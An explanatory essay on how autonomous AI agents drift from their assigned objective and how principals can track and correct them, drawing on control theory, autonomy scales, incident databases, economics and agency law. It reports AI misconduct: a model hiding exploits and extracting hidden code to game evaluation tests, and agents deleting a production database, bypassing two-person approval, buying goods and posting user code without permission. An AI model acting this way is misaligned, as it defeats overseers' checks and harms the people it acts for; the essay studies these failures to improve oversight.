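# Keeping autonomous AI agents tied to their assigned objective when they choose their own sources, subgoals and tools

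## What does it mean to keep an agent tied to its objective?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a computer command, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent may take hundreds of actions on a single request, and the principal will have specified very few of them. The agent decides the rest, including what to read, which intermediate goals to set and which tools to use.

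Agents are useful because they can choose their own sources, subgoals and tools, but that freedom also lets their work drift from what the principal wanted. Preventing this drift is a control problem in the engineering sense. Objective-tracking means repeatedly comparing the agent's work with the governing objective and correcting any difference. The governing objective is what the principal currently wants achieved, including the purpose behind the request and the limits on it.

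Suppose a health charity asks an agent for a report on hospital waiting times. The agent has three days, may use only public data, and may spend up to £300. The charity's director checks on it once a day. She wants the report because her trustees have to choose two regions for a new patient advice service, though she may not have said so in the request.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes to handle a request. Other agents differ in the details.

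The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model will read. In Codex, the prompt is a list that starts with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. A message about permissions comes next, covering the folders the agent may write to, its network access, and when it must ask before running a command. Any standing instructions from the user follow, with a short description of the machine, and the request comes last. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

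The harness sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message, which hands control back to the user, or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The charity's agent might search for waiting-time statistics, read the list of results, open a page, download a spreadsheet, and so on for several hundred rounds.

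Between rounds, the prompt grows only at the end. Even when the user changes the permissions partway through, Codex adds a new message and keeps the old one, because an unchanged beginning lets the system reuse earlier computation. But every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take into account in one call, and a long task will fill it. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the list of messages with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. Early versions of Codex had the model write a summary and continued from that. The current version gets back a list containing an encrypted item, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's latent understanding of the conversation. A principal can't read that item to check whether the original request is still intact.

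### Where the objective sits

For the agent, then, the charity's objective is a few lines in a user message. Training set the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to text) before the job began, and they don't change during the run. At step 300, the model's only information about the job is what that step's prompt contains.

This is why an agent can lose its objective even though the model hasn't changed. A summary may leave out the instruction "public data only". The instruction may also stay in the prompt but have less influence as the prompt grows. A 100-word request is a tenth of a 1,000-word prompt but a thousandth of a 100,000-word one, and the rest of that text, mostly tool output and the agent's own earlier reasoning, also affects the next choice. Researchers call a growing departure from the assigned goal during a task "goal drift", and they have run experiments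 on it and on what compaction drops. If the director never typed in her purpose, it was missing from the loop from the start.

The dependence on text also offers a remedy. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, had an agent spend ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. The agent's context was wiped or compacted 47 times, and its weights did not change. It kept to the task because the harness kept everything important in files, including the plan, the open questions and the person's earlier answers, and each new session read them before acting. Notes from early in the run also changed later behaviour. After one worker process ended its turn while the job it was watching was still running, a rule against this was added to every later worker's brief. When it happened again, the rule was made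 a guard in the harness, and the failure did not recur. This was a single campaign, and Nijkamp and colleagues present it only as an existence proof.

A bigger context window would not be a substitute. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers conflate the number of decisions a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and the whole system's ability to keep information from one session to the next. These vary independently. A model may have a very large window and still start each session with no information from the last. Good notes may get a model through a long task even if its window is small.

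### Sources, subgoals and tools

The choices the charity leaves open fall into three kinds, and each has its own typical error.

An agent's choice of sources can lead it away from its objective. Suppose an agent reporting on patient waiting times finds two public datasets. One counts from when a family doctor refers the patient, and the other from when the hospital accepts the referral. The agent uses the second because it is tidier and covers more regions, so every wait in its report leaves out the time between referral and acceptance. No command failed and the figures are correct for what they measure, but they answer a slightly different question from the one the agent was given.

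A subgoal is an intermediate goal that the agent adopts because it should serve the governing objective. "Make the regional figures comparable" is a sensible subgoal, but if the agent is still reconciling hospital codes on the evening of the second day and has written nothing, it is pursuing the subgoal at the expense of the objective. This problem can be less obvious when the subgoal is to pass an automatic check. In the ten-day campaign, a reviewing session with no memory of the conversation read a planned set of training tasks and found a way to satisfy the checker without solving the task. The agent then rebuilt the set.

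The typical error with tools is using a capability without the principal's permission. For example, if the most detailed tables sit behind a registration form, an agent whose browser can fill in forms might register in the charity's name and accept a licence. The authorization scope, the set of actions the principal has permitted, is often narrower than what the agent can technically do, and the harness may enforce only part of it. Codex's sandbox, for instance, covers its own command-line tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

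Similar behavior has appeared in tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it hiding exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness, though it notes that the wording of the evaluation's prompts can affect the rate.

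In practice, the three kinds can lead to one another. For example, an agent with a poor dataset may adopt the subgoal of repairing it, which may require a tool that nobody thought to prohibit.

### Open and closed loops

Heating on a timer runs for two hours every morning whatever the temperature of the room. Engineers call this open-loop control, meaning that the action follows a plan and isn't adjusted by measuring the result. If someone leaves a window open, the heating still runs for two hours and the room stays cold.

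A thermostat is a closed-loop controller. It has a reference value, say *r* = 20°C. If its sensor measures the room at *y* = 17°C, the error is *e* = *r* − *y* = 3°C. The sensor keeps measuring, and the heater runs until the error reaches zero. The loop corrects for any disturbance, even an unforeseen one such as an open window, provided the sensor picks up its effect and the heater is strong enough.

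An agent that runs in a loop and reads the results of its actions has closed-loop control over each action. If a download fails, for example, it tries another address. But the outer loop, which should keep the work tied to the objective, may still be open. The agent can respond sensibly to every error message for three days while nothing compares the draft with what the charity wanted. Closing the outer loop requires a counterpart for each part of the thermostat.

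| Part | Thermostat | The charity's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 20°C on the dial | The request, its purpose and its limits |
| Measurement | The sensor reads 17°C | A person or a model reads the draft, the sources and the spending so far |
| Error | 3°C too cold | "The clock starts too late"; "two regions are missing" |
| Correction | The heater runs | The agent changes dataset, drops a subgoal, or pauses to ask the director |

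The analogy is weakest at the reference value, because the agent's is in words. Twenty degrees has one meaning, but "hospital waiting times" could mean waits for planned surgery or waits in the emergency department, and either the average or the longest. The agent has to interpret the phrase before it can compare anything with it. If it misreads the phrase and checks its work against that misreading, it won't detect the mistake. Using another language model as the checker helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the misreading.

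The error has no agreed unit either. For example, there is no standard way to decide whether a missing region is worse than a clock that starts too late. Without a common scale, nobody can be certain that a correction has improved the report overall, or how large a departure should make the agent stop. Some parts of the objective can be measured (in pounds, hours or regions covered), and it is tempting to track only those.

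Nijkamp and colleagues dealt with this by turning the wording of the objective into tests before the work started. Each experiment had a card with its success criteria, a rule for stopping early and a cap on resources. A run counted as comparable only if its conditions had been measured, because requesting a setting does not guarantee getting it. The tests could also be wrong, and a reviewer caught one stopping rule that would have compared a run with a temporary dip in its control. Over the ten days, 30 such reviews produced seven critical findings. This approach suits reproducing a published result, where the outcome can be checked. It is less clear how much of it carries over to a report for trustees.

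The timing of checks also matters. Chen and colleagues observe across their corpus that a single pass-or-fail check at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by building signals for individual steps. If the director reads only the finished report, she can't correct the agent during the three days it is working.

### How long agents now work unaided

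*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

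METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate also doesn't apply to each task individually. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

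The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in the human timings changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those timings as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

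In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. That second result is more relevant to the charity, since no program can mark its report right or wrong.

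Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the gain. In September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks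 under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The charity's request is not especially well defined, and its director is away for most of the three days.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine at Google, while METR's chart shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same reliability. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. That seems fair for measuring ability. But a principal who wrote an ambiguous request still gets the wrong report, so the unadjusted figure may be a better guide to how well agents keep to their objective.

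Even the benchmark figure depends on whether the agent stayed within its task. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete varied heavily with how METR detected and scored cheating, so there was no settled figure until someone decided which completions to count.

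## How does more discretion change how closely an agent must be tracked?

The charity's director checks her agent's work once a day. With the same model, tools and request, she could have made it ask before every download, or gone on holiday and read the report when she returned. These arrangements differ in how many decisions the agent makes before anyone can correct it.

### Five roles for the user

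*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. To show the differences, it follows one request for research on the use of generative AI in the United States through all five levels, with the same model and tools.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can correct it |
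|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents while the user plans the work | She makes the decisions herself |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks alongside her | She can edit the plan or take over any task |
| Consultant | Plans and leads the work, and asks for her advice | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
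| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that needs approval | She can approve or refuse |
| Observer | Makes every decision | She can read the log and switch the agent off |

The change in the user's role from consultant to approver is easy to underrate because the agent asks her questions either way. The agent asks a consultant what she wants from the report, but it asks an approver to confirm a decision it has already made, such as to write a casual document in bullet points.

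The scale draws on older work in robotics, which supplied the definition of autonomy, and on research on supervisory control. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of machines that had fixed functions.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. So a better model doesn't automatically justify fewer checks, because someone must first establish that it departs from its objective less often.

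Feng and colleagues propose a test of how much human involvement an agent needs. Testers first run the agent alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. One weakness is that the test counts completed tasks, so an agent that finished by a route its principal had not permitted could appear to need less supervision than one that stopped to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol took such a route in METR's tests when it extracted hidden source code.

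### Discretion by type of decision

A single level for the whole agent is too coarse for the charity. The director might let the agent read any public data, have it tell her when it takes on a new subgoal, and require her approval before it registers for a site or spends money. She would then be roughly an observer for its sources and an approver for its tools in the same run.

The approver-level example from Feng and colleagues already works this way. The user lists in advance which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website, while the agent picks its own datasets and skips articles it can't open.

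Setting discretion separately for each type of decision lets the director focus on those where mistakes are frequent or hard to undo. An agent may often choose a mediocre source, but that is easy to replace the next morning, whereas a licence accepted in the charity's name could be difficult to withdraw from, even if the agent rarely accepts one.

### A simple model of drift

The effect of correction is easier to see in a small model, which is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *d*(*t*) be the agent's departure from its objective after *t* decisions, with zero meaning that it is exactly on course. Each decision changes the departure as follows:

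*d*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *k*)*d*(*t*) + *b* + noise

The bias *b* is the average amount that each decision adds in the same direction, which could come from a habit of preferring tidy datasets. The correction strength *k* is the share of the existing departure that checking removes at each step. The noise is error that averages out to zero.

With no correction, *k* = 0 and the average departure grows by *b* at every decision. The spread of the accumulated noise within a single run also grows, with the square root of the number of decisions.

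With correction (*k* between 0 and 1), the average departure stops growing when each step removes as much as it adds. That happens when *kd* = *b*, so the departure settles at *d* = *b*/*k*. For *b* = 0.01, strong correction with *k* = 0.1 holds the average at 0.1, while weak correction with *k* = 0.02 lets it reach 0.5. An agent that starts exactly on course would have these average departures:

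| Decisions made | No correction | *k* = 0.02 | *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The three agents are hard to tell apart after ten decisions, but after 300 the uncorrected one is 30 times as far off course as the one under strong correction. A short trial can therefore give a principal false confidence about a long run.

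More discretion can increase the departure in two ways. Having more options at each step gives bias more ways to enter, which raises *b*, and if people check the agent less often, *k* falls. If *b* doubles, *k* must also double to keep the departure the same. This kind of correction never brings the average departure to zero while the bias remains, so removing the cause can take less work. For example, if the director tells the agent to count waits from the family doctor's referral, she lowers *b* and needs to check less afterwards.

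Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted an equation of the same form to conversations with language models. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while the user pressed for anecdotes and a chattier style. In another, models played shop or airline customers in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They measured departure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's probabilities for the next piece of text and those of GPT-4.1, given the original goal and the same conversation.

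They then regressed the change in divergence from one turn to the next on its current level. The regression's constant corresponds to *b* and its slope to −*k*, which gives an equilibrium as in the model above. Divergence levelled off instead of growing. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer-service conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the language model.

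The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that divergence will level off in a long-running agent. The fitted slopes were all close to −1 or steeper. A slope of −1 means that the divergence at one turn has no bearing on the next, and random variation around a fixed average would also produce that slope. The fits therefore show that divergence didn't accumulate in these short dialogues, but they are much weaker evidence that something pulls it back. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the larger LLaMA 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the fall as consistent.

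### How often to check

The drift model assumes a small correction at every step. In practice, a principal usually checks the work at intervals, and each check takes time *c*. Suppose each decision has a small probability *r* of sending the work off course, after which every decision does harm *h* until a check catches the problem.

Checking once every *T* decisions costs *c*/*T* per decision. A departure is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, so on average it lasts for *T*/2 decisions, and the expected harm is *rhT*/2 per decision. The total cost per decision is

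*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second term large. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

Suppose a check takes four minutes of staff time, each misdirected decision takes two minutes to repair, and one decision in a thousand starts a departure. Then *c* = 4, *h* = 2 and *r* = 0.001, and the best interval between checks, *T*, is √4,000, or about 63 decisions. If wider discretion makes departures four times as frequent, *r* rises to 0.004 and *T* halves to about 32. The total time spent on checks and repairs doubles, from about 0.13 minutes per decision to 0.25, which uses up some of the time saved by giving the agent more freedom.

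If the charity's agent makes 100 decisions a day, the director's daily check is less frequent than the formula recommends. At the lower departure rate, the total time per decision is only about a tenth higher than it would be with the best interval. At the higher rate, it is about 0.44 minutes instead of 0.25. She doesn't need to know the numbers exactly, because checking half or twice as often as she should raises the total by only 25%.

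The formula assumes that each check catches every departure present. If each one catches only half, the average departure lasts for 3*T*/2 decisions and the best interval in the first example falls from 63 to 37. These figures still assume that the next check is just as likely to catch a departure that the last one missed. If the checker shares the agent's misreading of the request, checking more often won't help. The cost *c* should also include time spent on false alarms and the disruption to whoever has to answer.

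### Actions that can't be undone

The formula depends on harm building up gradually, so that a later check can limit it, but some actions do all their harm at once. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in roughly nine seconds. Scheduling a check after two decisions rather than 63 would have made no difference.

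An action like this needs a check beforehand. If *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *H* is the working time lost if it is, and *c* is the time the check takes, a check that reliably catches the mistake is worthwhile when *pH* > *c*. With a four-minute check and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, the loss would have to exceed 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours of work. That easily justifies a check before an action that could lose a company's database, but not before downloading a spreadsheet that might be the wrong one.

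Recognising an irreversible action is often harder than doing this calculation. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Changing a waiting list entry doesn't look destructive the way deleting a database does.

Wang and colleagues argue that the ability to undo an action can't be added afterwards, because reversal depends on what the action left intact. But a principal can restrict the agent in advance to operations that preserve the old version. If an agent can archive files but not delete them, someone doing an ordinary periodic check can still restore the files it moved by mistake.

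### When an agent should reconsider its plan

An agent can also check whether its current plan is still the best one, but this takes time too. AI researchers studied the trade-off long before language models. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared "bold" agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested both in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent fills holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter chooses. Textbooks usually summarise the results as showing that bold agents do better when the world changes slowly and cautious agents do better when it changes fast.

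In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld and got a somewhat different pattern. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the rate increased, and wasn't statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate.

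Pollack explains the curve by two kinds of harm that both grow as the world changes faster. In a slow world the agent has plenty of time to think, so reconsidering does little harm. As the world speeds up, an agent that keeps stopping to think falls behind. In a very fast world it can complete only a few tasks, so ignoring a good new opportunity also does a lot of harm.

With *c* fixed, the check-interval formula recommends more frequent checks as *r*, the rate of departures from the objective, rises. But each check may also set the agent back more because the world changes while it deliberates, which raises *c*. If *c* and *r* both double, the best interval stays the same.

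Pollack's committed agents screened out new options that conflicted with their plan, unless an option looked important enough to trigger a predefined override. The charity's agent could likewise finish reconciling the hospital codes without reconsidering at every step whether to continue, but stop if the publisher withdrew the dataset.

The Tileworld agents had an advantage over the charity's because the simulation kept score and they couldn't misunderstand what earned points. The experiments are therefore relevant to how long an agent should stick to a plan when its objective is clear, but they don't justify leaving its interpretation of the objective unchecked for as long.

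### What economists say about delegation

Economists study the related question of how much choice a principal should leave to an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. In the approach that goes back to Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, the principal sets which decisions are permitted and the agent picks one. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out which set of decisions the principal should permit, and show that when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, the best set is a single unbroken range.

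A standard textbook case shows why the range should widen as interests align. Suppose the right amount to spend on the charity's report could be anything from £0 to £300, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent can find out the amount. The agent leans towards spending £30 too much, and the charity's loss grows with the square of the error. The director's best policy is to let the agent choose freely up to a cap of £270. The cap takes effect only when the right amount is between £240 and £300, and the average of those amounts is £270. If the agent leans towards overspending by £90, the same reasoning gives a cap of £210. If it leans towards overspending by £150, its information is no longer useful to the director, and she should set the budget at £150 herself.

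*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares a principal who delegates a decision to a better-informed agent with one who asks the agent for advice and then decides herself. The principal does better by delegating as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme. This is a reason to hesitate before requiring an AI agent to get approval for everything, though the result concerns an agent that pursues its own interests and communicates strategically.

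These economic models treat misalignment as a fixed difference in preferences, which only partly describes language-model agents. An agent may have the same goals as the charity and still misread the request, and its bias may vary with the wording of the prompt or the contents of a web page. The director can't set a sensible cap until she has some estimate of that bias. In practice, she can apply the economists' advice by widening discretion for each type of decision after the agent has handled that type well, since a good record of choosing sources is weak evidence that it will handle payments well.

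### What 695 recorded failures show

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect of autonomy in reports of real failures. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, checked the candidates against news reports, and kept 695 cases in which a deployed agent had failed the people using or encountering it. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent acted on its own between points of involvement. They identified 12 kinds of failure, and one case could involve several. All 12 appeared at both levels. The four kinds that bear most directly on objective-tracking were distributed as follows, with percentages showing the share of cases at each level:

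| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 cases) | High autonomy (242 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond the task delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated interaction | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Permissions extend beyond their original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| No time to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

The category in the second row is much broader than goal drift, so the row doesn't show that autonomous agents drift less. The low-autonomy cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive within 16 hours of its release in 2016 as it adapted to what users sent it, and ChatGPT addressing people by names they had never given it. Neither system was partway through a long task. One high-autonomy case is closer to goal drift. Over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to cut its prices to zero and give away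 stock, until the business went broke.

A more basic problem is that the table lists counts of failures but not how often people used the systems. If the 43 low-autonomy cases came from a million sessions and the 13 high-autonomy cases from 100,000, drift would be about three times as frequent at high autonomy. With other session totals, it could be more frequent at low autonomy. Percentages of reported cases have the same problem, because they are still shares of failures.

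The reports are also a skewed sample. They probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and they omit failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed. Gradual drift seems especially likely to go unnoticed. The collection runs from 2016 to 2026 and its high-autonomy cases mostly come from the later years, so comparing autonomy levels partly means comparing old systems with new ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between their counts.

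The cases are more useful for showing how failures change with autonomy. When a less autonomous agent fails, the user typically gets a bad answer she can reject, but a more autonomous agent may already have acted. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. Required checks may also fail. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

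Neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether there was a checkpoint. Without that information and a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, nobody can use the cases to estimate the departure rate *r* in the check-interval formula.

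## What should the agent be tracking: an instruction, a purpose or a limit of authority?

Checking an agent's work against the wrong target keeps the work aimed at that target, as a thermostat set to the wrong temperature keeps the room there.

The drift model can include this mistake. Suppose every check uses a target that lies a distance *m* from the true objective. Each correction then removes a share *k* of the distance to that target:

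*d*(*t* + 1) = *d*(*t*) − *k*(*d*(*t*) − *m*) + *b* + noise

The average departure settles at *m* + *b*/*k*. With *b* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.5, raising *k* from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers it from 1.0 to 0.6, but even *k* = 1 leaves it at 0.51. Checking can also increase the departure early on. After ten decisions, an agent that starts on course is 0.10 off course with no checks and 0.39 off course with *k* = 0.1, because the checks pull it towards the wrong target.

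### Instruction, purpose, constraints and authority

The charity's director could compare her agent's work with four things. The literal instruction is the wording of her request. The purpose is her reason for making it, which is to inform the trustees' choice of two regions. Standing constraints are conditions that hold throughout the work, such as "public data only" or a charity policy against printing figures that could identify a patient. The authorization scope is the set of actions she has permitted.

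These often agree, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. Each pair can come apart, though:

| Pair | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| Instruction and purpose | The agent ranks individual hospitals. This is a report on hospital waiting times, but the trustees are choosing between regions. |
| Instruction and constraint | The director asks for waits "for every condition". One hospital treated two people with a rare disease, and printing their waits could identify them. |
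| Instruction and authority | She asks for the latest figures, which are behind a registration form that nobody has allowed the agent to sign. |
| Purpose and constraint | A leaked file of patient records would show exactly where waits are worst, but it isn't public data. |
| Purpose and authority | The agent emails hospital managers in the charity's name to ask about gaps in their figures. The answers would help and no rule forbids the email, but nobody has permitted the agent to write on the charity's behalf. |
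| Constraint and authority | The agent has permission to edit the shared draft and pastes in the figures for the two patients. The edit is allowed, but the result breaks the charity's policy. |

A finished task can hide that the agent exceeded its authority. In a programming case from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds the right fix for a user's error but also posts the user's code on a forum without permission.

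### Why no instruction covers everything

Writing a longer instruction can't fully solve the director's problem, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for an agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but people can hardly ever write one.

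People who write contracts can't foresee every situation, and thinking through even the foreseeable ones takes time. Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify afterwards. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. For the charity's report, ten events that may or may not happen, such as a site going offline or a region changing its boundaries, can combine in 1,024 ways.

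People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. The director can't sensibly choose a dataset before anyone has looked at what exists, so she may prefer to decide at her first daily check.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, and conclude that misspecifying them is routine and largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. An agent's written brief isn't a reward function, but it is incomplete for the same reasons, since the person writing it has limited time and foresight.

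Adding criteria can make the result worse if they cover only what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on teachers' pay. A bonus for test scores can draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, an agent whose brief requires 40 charts may produce them all but explain them poorly.

People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms aren't the whole agreement. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. She walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker's contract also includes implied terms, which she can work out from law, custom and what people around her would think.

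Much of that knowledge is in the text that language models learn from, so a current agent would probably know to avoid the vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's worker also has reasons to act on what she knows, because she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. An agent faces no comparable penalties during a run, so its training or the harness has to make it act on what it knows.

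A fixed rule such as "never break anything" wouldn't be enough either. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may still be wrong if the vase is sacred to those patients.

### How armies delegate

Armies have long needed subordinates to deal with situations that their orders don't cover. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a doctrine manual since superseded, contrasts detailed command with mission command. It traces mission command to the German *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission-type tactics"), which obliged officers to do what they personally judged the situation required, guided by the broader purpose of the task.

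Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and its end state, meaning the situation that should exist when it is over. Subordinates choose the method. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, explains that this is practical because when a route becomes impassable or a unit uses supplies faster than expected, the leader on the spot often understands the situation better than the people who wrote the plan.

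This would suit the charity's absent director too. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend wants orders that subordinates can carry out "without continuous communication or leader interaction".

Mission command has limits. The U.S. Army's 2012 definition allows "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, compares that definition with the newer one, which calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation". Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes a passage that favours short, general orders but still lets each level decide only "within his authority".

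Besides a well-written order, the approach depends on competence, trust and shared understanding, which are among the Army's seven principles of mission command. Soldiers can build these by training together, but an agent starting a new job for the charity has only what the harness puts in its prompt. The Army itself has found mission command difficult and, in its article on Townsend, acknowledges a gap between the doctrine and what some soldiers experience.

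### What the law allows an agent to do

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, puts the limit of authority first. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American common law, states that an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. The rule makes no exception for unauthorised acts that turn out well.

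In agency law, an agent's authority extends beyond the acts the principal lists. The Restatement's definition, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver told to take a package across the country can therefore buy petrol on the principal's account.

The rule also has a limit that matters for web agents. Open Casebook describes a case in which a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to sign it. Looking up a free table is like buying petrol for the journey, but accepting a site's licence in the charity's name may be closer to signing the arbitration agreement, even though the agent encounters it as just another checkbox.

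In agency law, purpose helps an agent interpret its instructions. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute who decides what would be best for her. The agent must interpret instructions as it reasonably believes the principal would want when it acts. The principal can also send new instructions while the agent is working, which raises the separate question of how training affects an agent's willingness to accept a changed objective.

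Authority can also lapse without a new instruction. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the charity announces on the second day that it has cancelled the advice service, the agent shouldn't keep spending the £300 just because nobody has withdrawn the budget. The agent needs to know what the report is for to recognise that the cancellation affects its authority.

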